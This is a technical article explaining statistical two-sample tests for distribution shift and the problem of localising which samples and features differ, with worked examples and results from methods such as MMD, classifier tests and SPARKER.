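# Localising distribution shift between two datasets: finding which samples and which features differ

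## Comparing two datasets with a statistical test

Distribution shift is a difference between the processes that generated two datasets. The term is most common in machine learning, where people train a model on one dataset and then run it on data collected later, in another place or with different instruments. Statisticians call the task of detecting such a difference the two-sample problem, and have many tests for it. Most of these tests assess only whether the two datasets differ overall, whereas localising a shift means identifying which samples and features differ.

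A probability distribution specifies how likely each possible value is, and a sample is a finite set of draws from it. We observe only the draws, and two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. For example, the counts from sixty rolls of a fair die will almost always differ from the counts from another sixty. A statistical test helps distinguish such chance differences from a difference between the distributions. The reference sample is the dataset that serves as the standard, such as a model's training data, and the comparison sample is the dataset compared with it, such as a month of data collected while the model is in use. Each row is one data point, which machine-learning papers also call a sample, and each column is a feature, such as an age, a voltage or a pixel.

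Two datasets can differ because of changes in the observed process, its environment or the sensors that record it, according to Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. Changes in traffic are an example of the first two. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a program to run the traffic lights at an intersection in Orem, Utah, on the hour from 7 to 8 in the morning, then tested it on other hours of the same Tuesday. The share of vehicles it got through fell as the mix of turning and through traffic moved away from that of the training hour, and a second experiment that held the number of vehicles fixed gave the same pattern. Sensors can cause a shift even when what they measure has not changed. Springer and Laio (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection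 with Interpretable Subspace Attribution*, compared heart recordings from groups of healthy people matched for age and sex, and detected shifts that came from a different mix of recording machines.

Whether two datasets differ, which samples differ and which features differ are separate questions, and answering one may not help with another. When a sensor wears out, every row after the fault changes, so a list of changed rows is almost useless to an engineer, who needs to know which feature changed. But if a new kind of defect appears in a few items on a production line, the engineer needs to find those items.

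A model maps an input x to an answer y. The relation between x and y can change, as when a symptom that used to indicate one disease now indicates another, or the inputs alone can change. The methods here compare only the inputs, so they don't need correct answers. A change in the inputs may leave a model's accuracy unchanged or severely reduce it. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, call these cases benign and malignant. They suggest a rough way to tell them apart, which is to pick the new samples that look least like the old data, get correct labels for them, and measure the model's accuracy on them. This check requires a method for finding those samples.

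### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A test starts from the null hypothesis that the distribution behind the reference sample, P, is the same as the distribution behind the comparison sample, Q. The analyst computes a test statistic from the two datasets, a single number that tends to be large when P and Q differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a significance level α, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

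A test raises a false alarm when it rejects a true null, and a valid test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. A miss occurs when the test fails to reject a false null. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and it depends on the kind and size of the difference and on the amount of data. A p-value above α doesn't show that the datasets come from the same distribution, because the test may have missed a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) write in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that a test "accepts" the null, but acknowledge in a footnote that this is an abuse of language.

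Computing a p-value requires the distribution of the test statistic under the null hypothesis, and often there is no usable formula for it. A permutation test estimates this distribution from the data. If both samples came from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "comparison" are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the same points is equally likely. The analyst therefore shuffles the labels and recomputes the statistic many times, then estimates the p-value from how often the shuffled statistic is at least as extreme as the original.

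Suppose a sensor gave the readings 10, 11, 12 and 14 in the reference sample and 13, 15, 16 and 17 in the comparison sample. The means are 11.75 and 15.25, a gap of 3.5. There are 70 ways to split the eight readings into two groups of four, and four of them produce a gap of 3.5 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057. At α = 0.05 the analyst does not reject, although the comparison readings look clearly higher. If the 13 and the 14 were swapped, the groups would not overlap and the p-value would be 2/70, about 0.029, the lowest possible with this statistic for two groups of four distinct readings. The test has very little power here because it rejects only when the groups are completely separated. With hundreds of points there are too many splits to enumerate, so analysts draw a thousand or so at random.

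More data raises power, but no sample size guarantees detection of every difference. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton et al., 2012) gives an example in which m² points are drawn from any continuous distribution, and a new distribution picks each of those points with equal probability. The two distributions are very different, because the new one contains only finitely many points. Yet m draws from the new distribution have a more than 60 per cent chance of containing no repeats, and a sample without repeats looks exactly like m fresh draws from the original. No test can tell the distributions apart in that case. A test can therefore have good power against only some kinds of difference, and choosing a statistic means guessing which kind is present.

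### The standard global tests

A global test gives one verdict for the two datasets as wholes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which dates from the 1930s, works on one feature at a time. For each value x, compute the share of reference readings at or below x and the share of comparison readings at or below x. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_comp(x)|

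For the eight sensor readings, D is 0.75, because three of the four reference readings are at or below 12 and none of the comparison readings are. For large samples of a continuous feature, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis does not depend on the shape of the feature's distribution, so a standard table gives the threshold. A p-value measures how hard a gap is to explain by chance, not how large it is or how much it matters. In the traffic study, a KS distance of only 0.02 could accompany an increase of about 50 per cent in travel time at the intersection.

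The KS test relies on putting values in order, and points with many features have no natural order. The usual workaround is to test each of the K features separately and reject only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, a threshold called the Bonferroni correction that limits false alarms. The heart recordings that Springer and Laio used have 782 features, so at α = 0.05 the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/782, or about 0.00006. Separate tests also miss a change in the correlation between two features if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

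Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all features together. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ standing for independent draws from P, and y and y′ for independent draws from Q,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E means the average over draws. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) has the same thing in plain terms: average similarity within each sample, less twice the average similarity between the samples. If P and Q are the same, points resemble their own group no more than the other and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the converse holds as well, so that only identical distributions give zero. This is not true of every kernel. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish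 two distributions with the same mean and variance, however different their shapes.

The width of the Gaussian kernel determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a common rule sets it from the median distance between points in the pooled data. A permutation test then gives the p-value. Computation time grows with the square of the number of points, so Rabanser and colleagues stopped running kernel tests beyond 1,000 new samples.

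The energy distance uses distances where MMD uses similarities:

2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

The energy distance is positive when points lie farther from the other sample than from their own. Statisticians developed it separately from MMD, and the link between the two was an open question for some years. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed that the energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel built from distances, so in practice the two tests are one method with different kernels. They also found that other kernels from the same family can give more powerful tests than the standard one.

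A nearest-neighbour test compares the two samples more locally. It pools them, finds each point's k nearest neighbours, and counts how often a point and its neighbour come from the same sample. If the distributions differ, points tend to have more neighbours from their own sample, so the count goes up. Schilling, in *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*, and Henze (1988), in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test*, proposed this test.

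The level to expect by chance follows from counting. Let the reference sample have n points and the comparison sample m, with N = n + m. Under shuffled tags, any neighbour of a reference point is equally likely to be any of the other N − 1 points, of which n − 1 are reference points. The expected share of same-sample neighbours is therefore

[n(n − 1) + m(m − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

If the two datasets come from the same distribution, the expected share of points whose nearest neighbour is in their own dataset depends on the sizes of the datasets. It is almost exactly one half with 500 points in each, but 82 per cent with 900 in one and 100 in the other, so using one half as the baseline in the second case would suggest a shift where there is none.

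The test has changed little since the 1980s, though work on it continues. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (Kanekar, 2025) proves that letting k grow with the size of the data increases power. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts only the neighbours of reference points, which saves computation when the reference sample is smaller. The paper uses this test to compare a language model's internal states on a prompt with its states on the response. A mismatch can be a sign that the model has made something up.

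The classifier two-sample test measures how well a classifier can predict which dataset a point came from. Every reference point is labelled 0 and every comparison point 1, and the two sets are shuffled together. Any classifier can be trained on part of the data, and its accuracy is measured on the rest. If P = Q, the points carry no information about their labels, so with balanced data each prediction is correct with probability 1/2 and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. For large test sets the accuracy is then close to normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), where n now means the number of held-out points. With 1,000 held-out points the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above roughly 52.6 per cent is enough to reject P = Q at α = 0.05.

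Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52 per cent, their formula gives about a 35 per cent chance of detection with 1,000 held-out points and 99 per cent with 10,000. Examples used for testing cannot be used for training, so a flexible classifier that needs many training examples leaves fewer for the test. One of their experiments tested whether papers on Bayesian methods could be distinguished from papers on deep learning, using 216 held-out examples. The test with a small neural network detected the difference in every run, the standard MMD test in 91 per cent of runs, and a faster approximation to MMD in 26 per cent. The two sets of papers cover different subjects, so the difference is present throughout both datasets.

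A classifier's accuracy on its own training data is over-optimistic because it can memorise tags that carry no information, as *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) points out. Chance accuracy is one half only when the samples are the same size. With 900 reference points and 100 comparison points, a classifier that always predicts "reference" scores 90 per cent without having learned anything. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) describes random forests (classifiers that pool the votes of many decision trees) doing this when the null hypothesis is true and the training set is large and unbalanced.

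### The density ratio

Each of these tests reduces the comparison to a single number, even though the result may vary across the data. Springer and Laio point out that global tests are not designed to return the samples behind a discrepancy or the features that support it. Adapting them to do so is not simple. Rabanser and colleagues tried to find individual samples whose removal would sharply raise a test's p-value, and judged the results "unremarkable".

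The quantity that describes the difference place by place is the density ratio. Write p(x) for the density of the reference distribution at a point x, meaning how thickly its draws fall around x, and q(x) for the density of the comparison distribution. The ratio is

r(x) = q(x) / p(x)

If r(x) = 1 everywhere, the distributions are the same. Where r(x) = 3, comparison data occur three times as often as under the reference distribution (an over-density). Where r(x) is below 1, they occur less often (an under-density).

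The ratio r(x) affects the mix of points around x. In Kanekar's set-up, a pooled point at x comes from the comparison sample with probability m q(x) / [n p(x) + m q(x)], or m r(x) / [n + m r(x)]. With equal sample sizes and r(x) = 3, three quarters of the points near x should be comparison points. With the same ratio but 900 reference points and 100 comparison points, one quarter should be, compared with one tenth of the pooled sample overall.

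Most methods estimate the ratio directly, because estimating p and q separately and dividing works badly with many features. According to Gretton and colleagues, the error of a standard density estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of points and d the number of features. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 18 times as much data with one feature and a million times as much with twenty. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the ratio from the mix of tags among nearby points, and a trained classifier's output can be converted into an estimate of it. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) models the ratio's logarithm as a sum of a few bell-shaped bumps, each of which can move to a region where the two samples differ.

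## Why a test on whole datasets can miss a small shift

A fault on a production line may spoil one item in two hundred and leave the others exactly as they were. Data from after the fault are then a mixture of two populations. Let ε be the shift fraction, the share of the comparison sample that comes from the new population, and let S be that population's distribution. A comparison point comes from S with probability ε and from the reference distribution P otherwise, so the comparison distribution is

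Q = (1 − ε)P + εS

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = ε(S − P). Even if the spoiled items look nothing like the good ones, the difference between the whole datasets is only ε times the difference between spoiled and good items. The dilution argument is that a global test has to detect this smaller difference against the chance variation of all the points in both datasets, and that variation does not shrink with ε.

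### How the difference shrinks

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their probabilities for the same event. For any event A,

Q(A) − P(A) = ε[S(A) − P(A)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation distance between P and Q is at most ε. It equals ε only if S and P do not overlap. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is computed only from events of the form "the reading is at or below x", so its true value is also at most ε.

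MMD shrinks faster. For each place z, take the average similarity between z and a draw from P. These averages form a profile of P, and MMD is a distance between the profiles of two distributions. An average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so the gap between the profiles of Q and P is ε times the gap between those of S and P. The test uses the squared distance, which gives

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, S)

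With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² never exceeds 2, so here it is at most 2ε². The energy distance is an MMD with a different kernel, so it also shrinks in proportion to ε². Even when P and Q are the same, the estimate of MMD² varies in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points in each sample. The effect of the shift is therefore distinguishable from this variation only when nε² is large enough.

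Suppose the two datasets are the same size, and a classifier labels every point in some region A "comparison" and every other point "reference". It labels a comparison point correctly with probability Q(A) and a reference point correctly with probability 1 − P(A). Its accuracy is the average of the two, 1/2 + [Q(A) − P(A)]/2. Since Q(A) − P(A) is at most ε, no classifier can have accuracy above 1/2 + ε/2.

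Lopez-Paz and Oquab derived an approximation for the accuracy test that converts this limit into a sample size. The last column below shows how many held-out points the best possible classifier needs for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level.

| Shift fraction ε | MMD² relative to a complete shift | Best possible accuracy | Held-out points for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 55% | about 600 |
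| 5% | 0.0025 | 52.5% | about 2,500 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 50.5% | about 62,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 50.25% | about 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 50.05% | about 6 million |

If the shifted fraction ε is ten times smaller, detecting the shift takes a hundred times as much data. The accuracy test needs about 1.24√n shifted points among n held-out points.

### A worked example

In a 20-feature benchmark for localisation methods, the reference sample has 50,000 points, and the comparison sample has 50,000 points from the same distribution plus 250 from a new population. The shift fraction is 250/50,250, or about 0.5 per cent.

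The analyst trains a classifier on half the data and holds out the other half, about 25,000 points from each dataset. Even the best possible classifier would make only about 124 more correct predictions than the 25,000 expected from guessing. The standard deviation of the number of correct guesses is 112, and the test rejects only if the excess is above 184, so its power is about 30 per cent. Raising the power to 80 per cent at the same shift fraction would take about 250,000 held-out points.

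Now suppose that the 250 extra points lie close together, in a region where each dataset also has 100 background points. The region holds 350 comparison points and 100 reference points. If the datasets came from the same distribution, about 225 of these 450 points would be comparison points, with a standard deviation of 10.6. The actual count is nearly 12 standard deviations above 225. An analyst who didn't know where to look, and applied a Bonferroni correction for a trillion candidate regions, would need an excess of only about 7.5 standard deviations for significance.

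Both calculations use the same 250 points but compare them with different amounts of background. Grosso and colleagues give the rule of thumb that N anomalous points in a neighbourhood of n points in total stand out by about N/√n standard deviations. For the small region, this ratio is 250/√450, or 11.8. It falls to 1.8 if the neighbourhood grows to include 10,000 background points from each dataset, and to 0.8 for the full 100,250 points.

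The 30 per cent figure depends on the usual threshold for the accuracy test, which treats every held-out prediction as an independent coin toss. The ideal classifier in this example would predict "reference" everywhere outside the region. If the held-out set has equal numbers from the two datasets, the number of correct predictions after shuffling the labels then depends only on how the labels fall among the 225 or so held-out points inside the region, and its standard deviation drops from 112 to about 15. A permutation test on this classifier would almost always reject. But the classifier has to learn where the region is from the training half and predict the same label everywhere else. If its predictions outside the region are mixed, as they often will be after training on noise, the standard deviation goes back to about 112. The permutation test therefore avoids dilution only if the classifier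 has already localised the shift.

### Features that did not change

Dilution also happens across features. A shift in three features out of twenty increases the distance between a shifted point and a background point, but the other seventeen features add random variation to every distance.

Suppose the features are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the new population's mean differs by 2 in three of them. The squared distance between two background points has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d), where d is the number of features. The shift adds 3 × 2² = 12 to the mean squared distance between a background point and a shifted one. That increase is 2.4 standard deviations if the analyst measures distance in the three affected features alone, just under one with twenty features, and 0.3 with two hundred. MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the energy distance and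 nearest-neighbour tests all use these distances.

More features do not always lower power. Grosso and colleagues varied the number of features describing simulated sprays of particles, with an anomaly fraction of 1 per cent, and the power of every method they tried stayed about the same. Their features came from a neural network that they had fine-tuned to tell types of spray apart, so the additional ones were probably not pure noise, as columns added from a database might be.

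Testing each feature separately avoids the noise in distances but requires a multiple-testing correction. A single two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects at about 2 standard deviations. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises to 3.0 for 20 features and 4.0 for the 782 features of the heart recordings. Reaching 80 per cent power then takes about twice as much data as a single test does for 20 features, and three times as much for 782. These increases are small compared with the hundredfold increase needed when ε falls tenfold.

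The bigger problem is that each one-feature test still compares whole datasets. In the worked example, the true Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 0.005 in any feature. With 50,000 points in each sample, the threshold at the 5 per cent level is about 0.0086, or about 0.0116 after correcting for 20 features. The test would usually miss the shift even if the analyst picked the right feature in advance and all 250 new readings lay above the old range, where they would be obvious on a plot.

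Looking at features one at a time can also miss a shift that is obvious in two dimensions. Grosso and colleagues simulated data in four clusters at the corners of a square and added a small new cluster in the empty middle. A detector that scores each feature by how far a value lies in that feature's tail tagged none of the new points, because the middle of the square is not in the tail of either feature. Detectors that measure distances using both features together tagged all of them.

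### Whether more data solves the problem

Many global tests, including MMD with a Gaussian kernel, are consistent, meaning that for any fixed difference between P and Q their power tends to 1 as the samples grow. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *LOTTERY* for a test that adds up several scores learned from the reference sample, provided that at least one of the scores would give a consistent test by itself. Dilution is compatible with consistency because it only affects how much data a consistent test needs, which grows as 1/ε². A company with hundreds of millions of records may therefore have enough data to detect a shift fraction of 0.1 per cent.

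Other analysts cannot get more data, or can get more of only one kind. Often they have a large reference sample built up over years and a comparison sample of a few dozen points. Tian and colleagues ran tests in this setting on a standard synthetic problem, a grid of small Gaussian clusters in which the two distributions differ in fine structure. One baseline was MMD-FUSE, an MMD test that combines many kernels. With 50 comparison points, increasing the reference sample from 100 to 1,000 raised its power only from 0.12 to 0.15. With 4,000 reference points, increasing the comparison sample from 20 to 100 raised it from 0.06 to 0.41. Their own method, which does not have to split the 50 comparison points between training and testing, rose in power from 0.08 to 0.73 in the first of these experiments. The shift in this problem is not confined to a small share of the data, so the results are evidence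 about scarce comparison points rather than about small ε.

Consistency also does not determine which test is best at a given sample size, since each test still detects some kinds of difference better than others. LOTTERY therefore combines scores, including a point's distance from the reference mean, which responds to global changes, and its distance to its nearest reference points, which responds to local ones.

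### Tests for sparse and local differences

The dilution argument applies to statistics that average over everything. Statisticians have long had others that do not.

Higher criticism, an idea of John Tukey's that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004, is for cases where a few of many features have changed. It starts from one p-value per feature. If nothing has changed, about 5 per cent of the p-values fall below 0.05 and about 1 per cent below 0.01. For each cutoff, the method measures how many standard deviations the observed share is above the expected share, and its statistic is the largest of these excesses. With 1,000 independent features and no change, about 50 p-values would fall below 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 7. Finding 80 would therefore be more than 4 standard deviations too many, even if no single p-value passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005. The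 method reduces the loss of power caused by unaffected features, but it does not help with a small ε, because each p-value still comes from a test on all the rows.

Scan statistics look for the samples that differ. The analyst slides a window across the data, compares the count inside it with the count that the reference sample predicts, and keeps the largest discrepancy. A permutation test repeats the whole search on shuffled labels, so the threshold accounts for looking in many places. Epidemiologists use such scans to find clusters of disease. Scanning gets harder as the number of features grows. Cutting each of 20 features in half gives more than a million boxes, so the 100,250 points of the worked example would average about one point per ten boxes.

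A nearest-neighbour test also works locally, but then averages over every point. In the worked example, a point inside the region comes from the same dataset as its neighbour about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent elsewhere. Since the region holds fewer than one point in two hundred, the overall share rises by only 0.0007. That rise is about a third of a standard deviation with one neighbour per point and could be about three with 100, so using more neighbours can let the test detect the shift, as long as most of those 100 neighbours still lie inside the region. Another option is to score each point by its own neighbour counts instead of averaging them.

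*Multi-resolution two-sample comparison through the divide-merge Markov tree* (Soriano and Ma, 2018) addresses the trade-off between local and global power with a method that cuts the data space in half along one feature, cuts each half again, and so on. For each box, the method estimates the probability that the two distributions split their points between its two halves in different proportions. It shares information between neighbouring boxes, since a difference in one place makes a difference next to it more likely. It also adapts the cuts to the data to avoid filling the space with empty boxes.

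Their simulations compared this tree with a nearest-neighbour test and the Cramér test, which uses average distances in the same way as the energy distance. In one scenario with a local difference, 90 per cent of each sample came from the same broad cluster and 10 per cent from a narrow cluster centred at 0.90 in one sample and 0.88 in the other. This shifts the overall mean by 0.002, while the standard deviation is about 0.2. The tree did best here and the Cramér test did extremely poorly. When an entire two-dimensional normal distribution shifted sideways, the Cramér test was more powerful than the tree, though by a smaller margin. The nearest-neighbour test was good at detecting local differences but inefficient at detecting global ones.

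Soriano and Ma also applied the tree to two blood samples from one patient, each with more than 300,000 cells and seven measurements per cell. Some cells in one sample carried an added gene. The tree found a box containing 0.22 per cent of the cells in that sample and 0.006 per cent of those in the other, or roughly 660 cells against 18. These cells were of the type that the experiment should have produced. If this were the only difference between the samples, the best possible classifier would identify which sample a cell came from with an accuracy of about 50.1 per cent.

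*On the Exploration of Local Significant Differences For Two-Sample Test* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent local method, MEMaBiD. It places up to 20 kernels in the data space and trains their positions and shapes on part of the data. Each kernel can stretch by different amounts in different directions. Across 16 datasets, MEMaBiD's average power was 0.91, against 0.86 for an MMD test that combines several kernels and 0.81 for a test of held-out classifier accuracy. A further step divides the space into boxes and reports the ones that differ. The probability of reporting any box wrongly is guaranteed to stay below a set limit only if the p-values of unchanged boxes are independent. The main experiments vary the sample size but not the shift fraction ε, so they don't show how well the method works when ε is small.

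### SPARKER

SPARKER (Grosso et al., 2025; revised 2026) addresses the dilution argument most directly. It is a global test, but most of its evidence comes from a few small regions.

SPARKER's model of the log density ratio has M movable bumps, usually five, each of them a Gaussian kernel. Kernel i has an amplitude aᵢ, which is positive for an over-density and negative for an under-density. Write kᵢ(x) for the similarity between a point x and the kernel's centre. The model is

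f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ(x) kᵢ(x), with pᵢ(x) = kᵢ(x) / Σⱼ kⱼ(x)

The factor pᵢ(x) is kernel i's share of the total similarity at x. Where one kernel dominates, the others contribute little, and training pushes them elsewhere. Grosso and colleagues call this competition. In a small experiment with two kernels and two anomalies of different strength, both kernels ended up on the stronger anomaly when the factor was left out, but each found a different anomaly when it was included.

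Training minimises

L = w Σ_ref (e^{f(x)} − 1) − Σ_comp f(x)

where the sums run over the reference and comparison points and w is the size of the comparison sample divided by that of the reference sample. Minimising L raises f around comparison points and lowers it around reference points. Where the two samples balance, the best value of f is zero, which is also its value far from every kernel. The unchanged bulk of the data therefore uses up none of the model's few parameters.

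A narrow kernel responds only to points near it, so it may never reach a distant anomaly. Training therefore starts with very wide kernels and narrows them steadily, from twice the 99th percentile of the distances between points to half the 1st percentile.

A search like this always turns up something that looks unusual by chance, and more so with every added kernel. To set the threshold, Grosso and colleagues repeat the entire training on 300 datasets resampled from anomaly-free data, recording the statistic −2L at several kernel widths each time. They then compute a p-value for the real data at each width and average the largest −log p with the mean −log p. They get the final p-value by comparing this number with the same combination from the 300 runs. Because those runs include the same search, chance findings raise the threshold and reduce power but do not produce extra false alarms.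 The procedure needs a large supply of clean reference data, and 300 runs cannot give a p-value below 1/301, or about 0.003.

Grosso and colleagues measured power at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and calibrated every method in the same way. The table shows some of their results. SPARKER has five kernels, and the MMD and Falkon columns show results for the largest versions they ran. Falkon trains a kernel classifier and computes a likelihood ratio from it. The neighbour test includes a correction for unequal sample sizes.

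| Shift | Size relative to background | SPARKER | MMD | Neighbour test | Falkon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature, bump in the dense part | 4.5% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 1 feature, bump in the tail | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1 feature, bump in the far tail | 0.25% | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 2 features, cluster in the dense part | 1% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 2 features, cluster in an empty area | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
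| 5 features, new heavy particle | 0.125% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 2 features, one whole cluster narrows | not a rare shift | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The tail results contradict the simplest form of the dilution argument. The comparison sample in the one-feature experiments had about 2,000 background points, and the bump in the tail amounted to ten points, far fewer than √2,000 ≈ 45. SPARKER still detected the bump in 80 per cent of runs, because the ten points fell in a stretch where only about two background points would normally fall. Global MMD had almost no power to detect it.

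SPARKER's advantage disappears in the dense part of the data, where each neighbourhood holds a lot of background. MMD was better on the one-feature bump, and every method was weak in two features. SPARKER also did much worse than MMD when a whole cluster narrowed. This is to be expected, since a few local kernels poorly describe a change that affects every point in a cluster.

The five-feature results depend on the number of kernels. With two kernels, the power for the heavy particle was 0.70, well above all the alternatives, but with the default five it was about the same as Falkon's. An analyst rarely knows in advance how many regions have changed, so the fairer number to compare with the rest is 0.66, the power of a test that combines the two versions.

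None of the baselines tested held-out classifier accuracy. Falkon is the closest, but it computes its statistic on its training data and relies on calibration to correct for that. In the experiments, SPARKER outperformed standard MMD and neighbour tests on several rare shifts, but it was not compared with the accuracy test in the worked example.

Grosso and colleagues also tried data with many more features. They mixed lines that a language model had written in imitation of Dante's *Divine Comedy* into samples of 1,000 lines, each represented by 384 numbers. When 5 per cent of the lines were imitations, SPARKER detected them nearly every time, with at least five times the power of the baselines. Many of the imitations began with the same few phrases and so probably lay close together, which suits a local method.

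### Detecting a shift without finding it

A test on whole datasets can detect a shift but give little idea of which points are responsible. It can also miss a shift altogether if the points that changed are diluted by the many that didn't. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) generated streams of artificial loan applications and changed the approval rule for a random subgroup, such as applicants in a certain range of ages and salaries. Four widely used drift detectors monitored the errors of a model trained under the old rule. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10 per cent of the data or more, but none was satisfactory below that. Smaller subgroups led to more misses but no more false alarms. In one example with a 2 per cent subgroup, the model's accuracy on the subgroup fell to zero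 while its overall accuracy dropped by about 2 per cent.

Only the target variable, the answer that the model predicts, changes in this benchmark, so the inputs contain no shift for a two-sample test to detect at any subgroup size. The benchmark is still relevant because the error rate is averaged over the whole stream, so it changes very little when only a small part of the stream changes.

SPARKER detected the bump in the dense part of one feature in 92 per cent of runs, but located it poorly. Grosso and colleagues used the model's score to tag individual points, with a cutoff that tags 5 per cent of background points. This tagged 22 per cent of the points in the bump. With about 90 bump points and 2,000 background points, that is roughly 20 correct tags and 100 wrong ones.

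Much of this is unavoidable, because even at the centre of the bump, background points outnumber the new ones by nearly two to one, and nothing in a single reading distinguishes them. A detector given the exact position of the bump could have tagged about 56 per cent of its points at the same cutoff. SPARKER tagged 22 per cent, partly because the tagging experiment trains the model on only half the data at a time.

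Donoho and Jin found a similar gap in theory, using a model in which a small share of many independent measurements have a slightly raised mean. For a certain range of shares and increases, the probability that higher criticism detects that some measurements have changed tends to 1 as the number of measurements grows, although no method can reliably identify which ones.

A method can also pick out the shifted points and still have little power as a test on the whole dataset. Isolation forest scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. On the bump in the tail, it flagged all ten new points at the 5 per cent cutoff. But when Grosso and colleagues averaged its scores over the whole comparison sample to make a global test, the power was only 0.26, because averaging with 2,000 other points hid the ten high scores.

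## What it means for a sample to belong to the shift

Counting correct and wrong tags requires a record of which points are shifted. A simulation has this record because the experimenter added the shifted points. In real data, the analyst knows only each point's values and which dataset it came from. Researchers use three different definitions of a shifted point.

Under the density-ratio definition, a point belongs to the shift if the ratio r(x) at its position differs from 1. Under the excess-mass definition, a region is shifted if it holds a clearly larger share of one dataset than of the other. Under the new-population definition, a point belongs to the shift if it came from a process that was absent from the reference data. The first two definitions depend only on position, so they always classify points with identical values the same way. The third depends on which process produced each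 point, so one of two identical points can belong to the shift while the other does not.

### The drift locus

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *Localization of Concept Drift*, gave the density-ratio definition a formal basis. Concept drift is the machine-learning term for a distribution that changes over time, and they treat the time at which a point arrived, "before" or "after", as a random variable T. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, write the set of drifting points as

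L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)}

If the comparison sample makes up 40 per cent of the pooled data, then x is drifting when the probability that a point at x comes from the comparison sample is not 40 per cent. This happens whenever r(x) differs from 1.

*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent definition. The drift locus is the smallest set L such that the two datasets have the same distribution outside L and L holds the same share of each dataset. This set is unique, apart from differences of probability zero, and is empty only if there is no drift.

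The condition on shares matters when groups change in size. Suppose the reference data form two clusters with half the points each, and the comparison data have the same clusters with 60 and 40 per cent of the points. Setting aside either cluster leaves two identical distributions, so under the first condition alone either could be the locus. With the condition on shares, the locus is both clusters together. This is reasonable, because the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the first cluster gained points or the second lost them. If each cluster started with 50 points, the split would be 60/40 whether the first grew to 75 or the second shrank to 33. Deciding between these explanations takes outside information, such as how long each collection ran.

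### Adding a few points changes the ratio everywhere

In the worked example, 50,000 of the 50,250 points in the comparison sample are background, so wherever there are no new points, the sample's normalised density is 0.995 times the reference density. Read strictly, the density-ratio definition therefore marks the whole space as shifted, except for a thin boundary around the new cluster where r(x) passes through 1.

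No test on this dataset could confirm that the background has changed. The probability that a point comes from the comparison sample is 50 per cent in the background and 50.125 per cent in the pooled data. Even with 100,000 random points, the share from the comparison sample has a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.125-point difference.

Algorithms for finding the locus therefore use a tolerance. The one in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* trains a classifier to predict T and marks x if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the prediction at x and the overall proportion exceeds a threshold θ. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. With perfect predictions, it would be about 0.16 inside the small region of the worked example and 0.000003 outside it, so almost any threshold gives the same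 answer. The choice of threshold matters more in the 60/40 example. With equal sample sizes, the divergence is 0.004 in the cluster that grew and 0.006 in the cluster that shrank, so a threshold of 0.005 would mark only the cluster that shrank.

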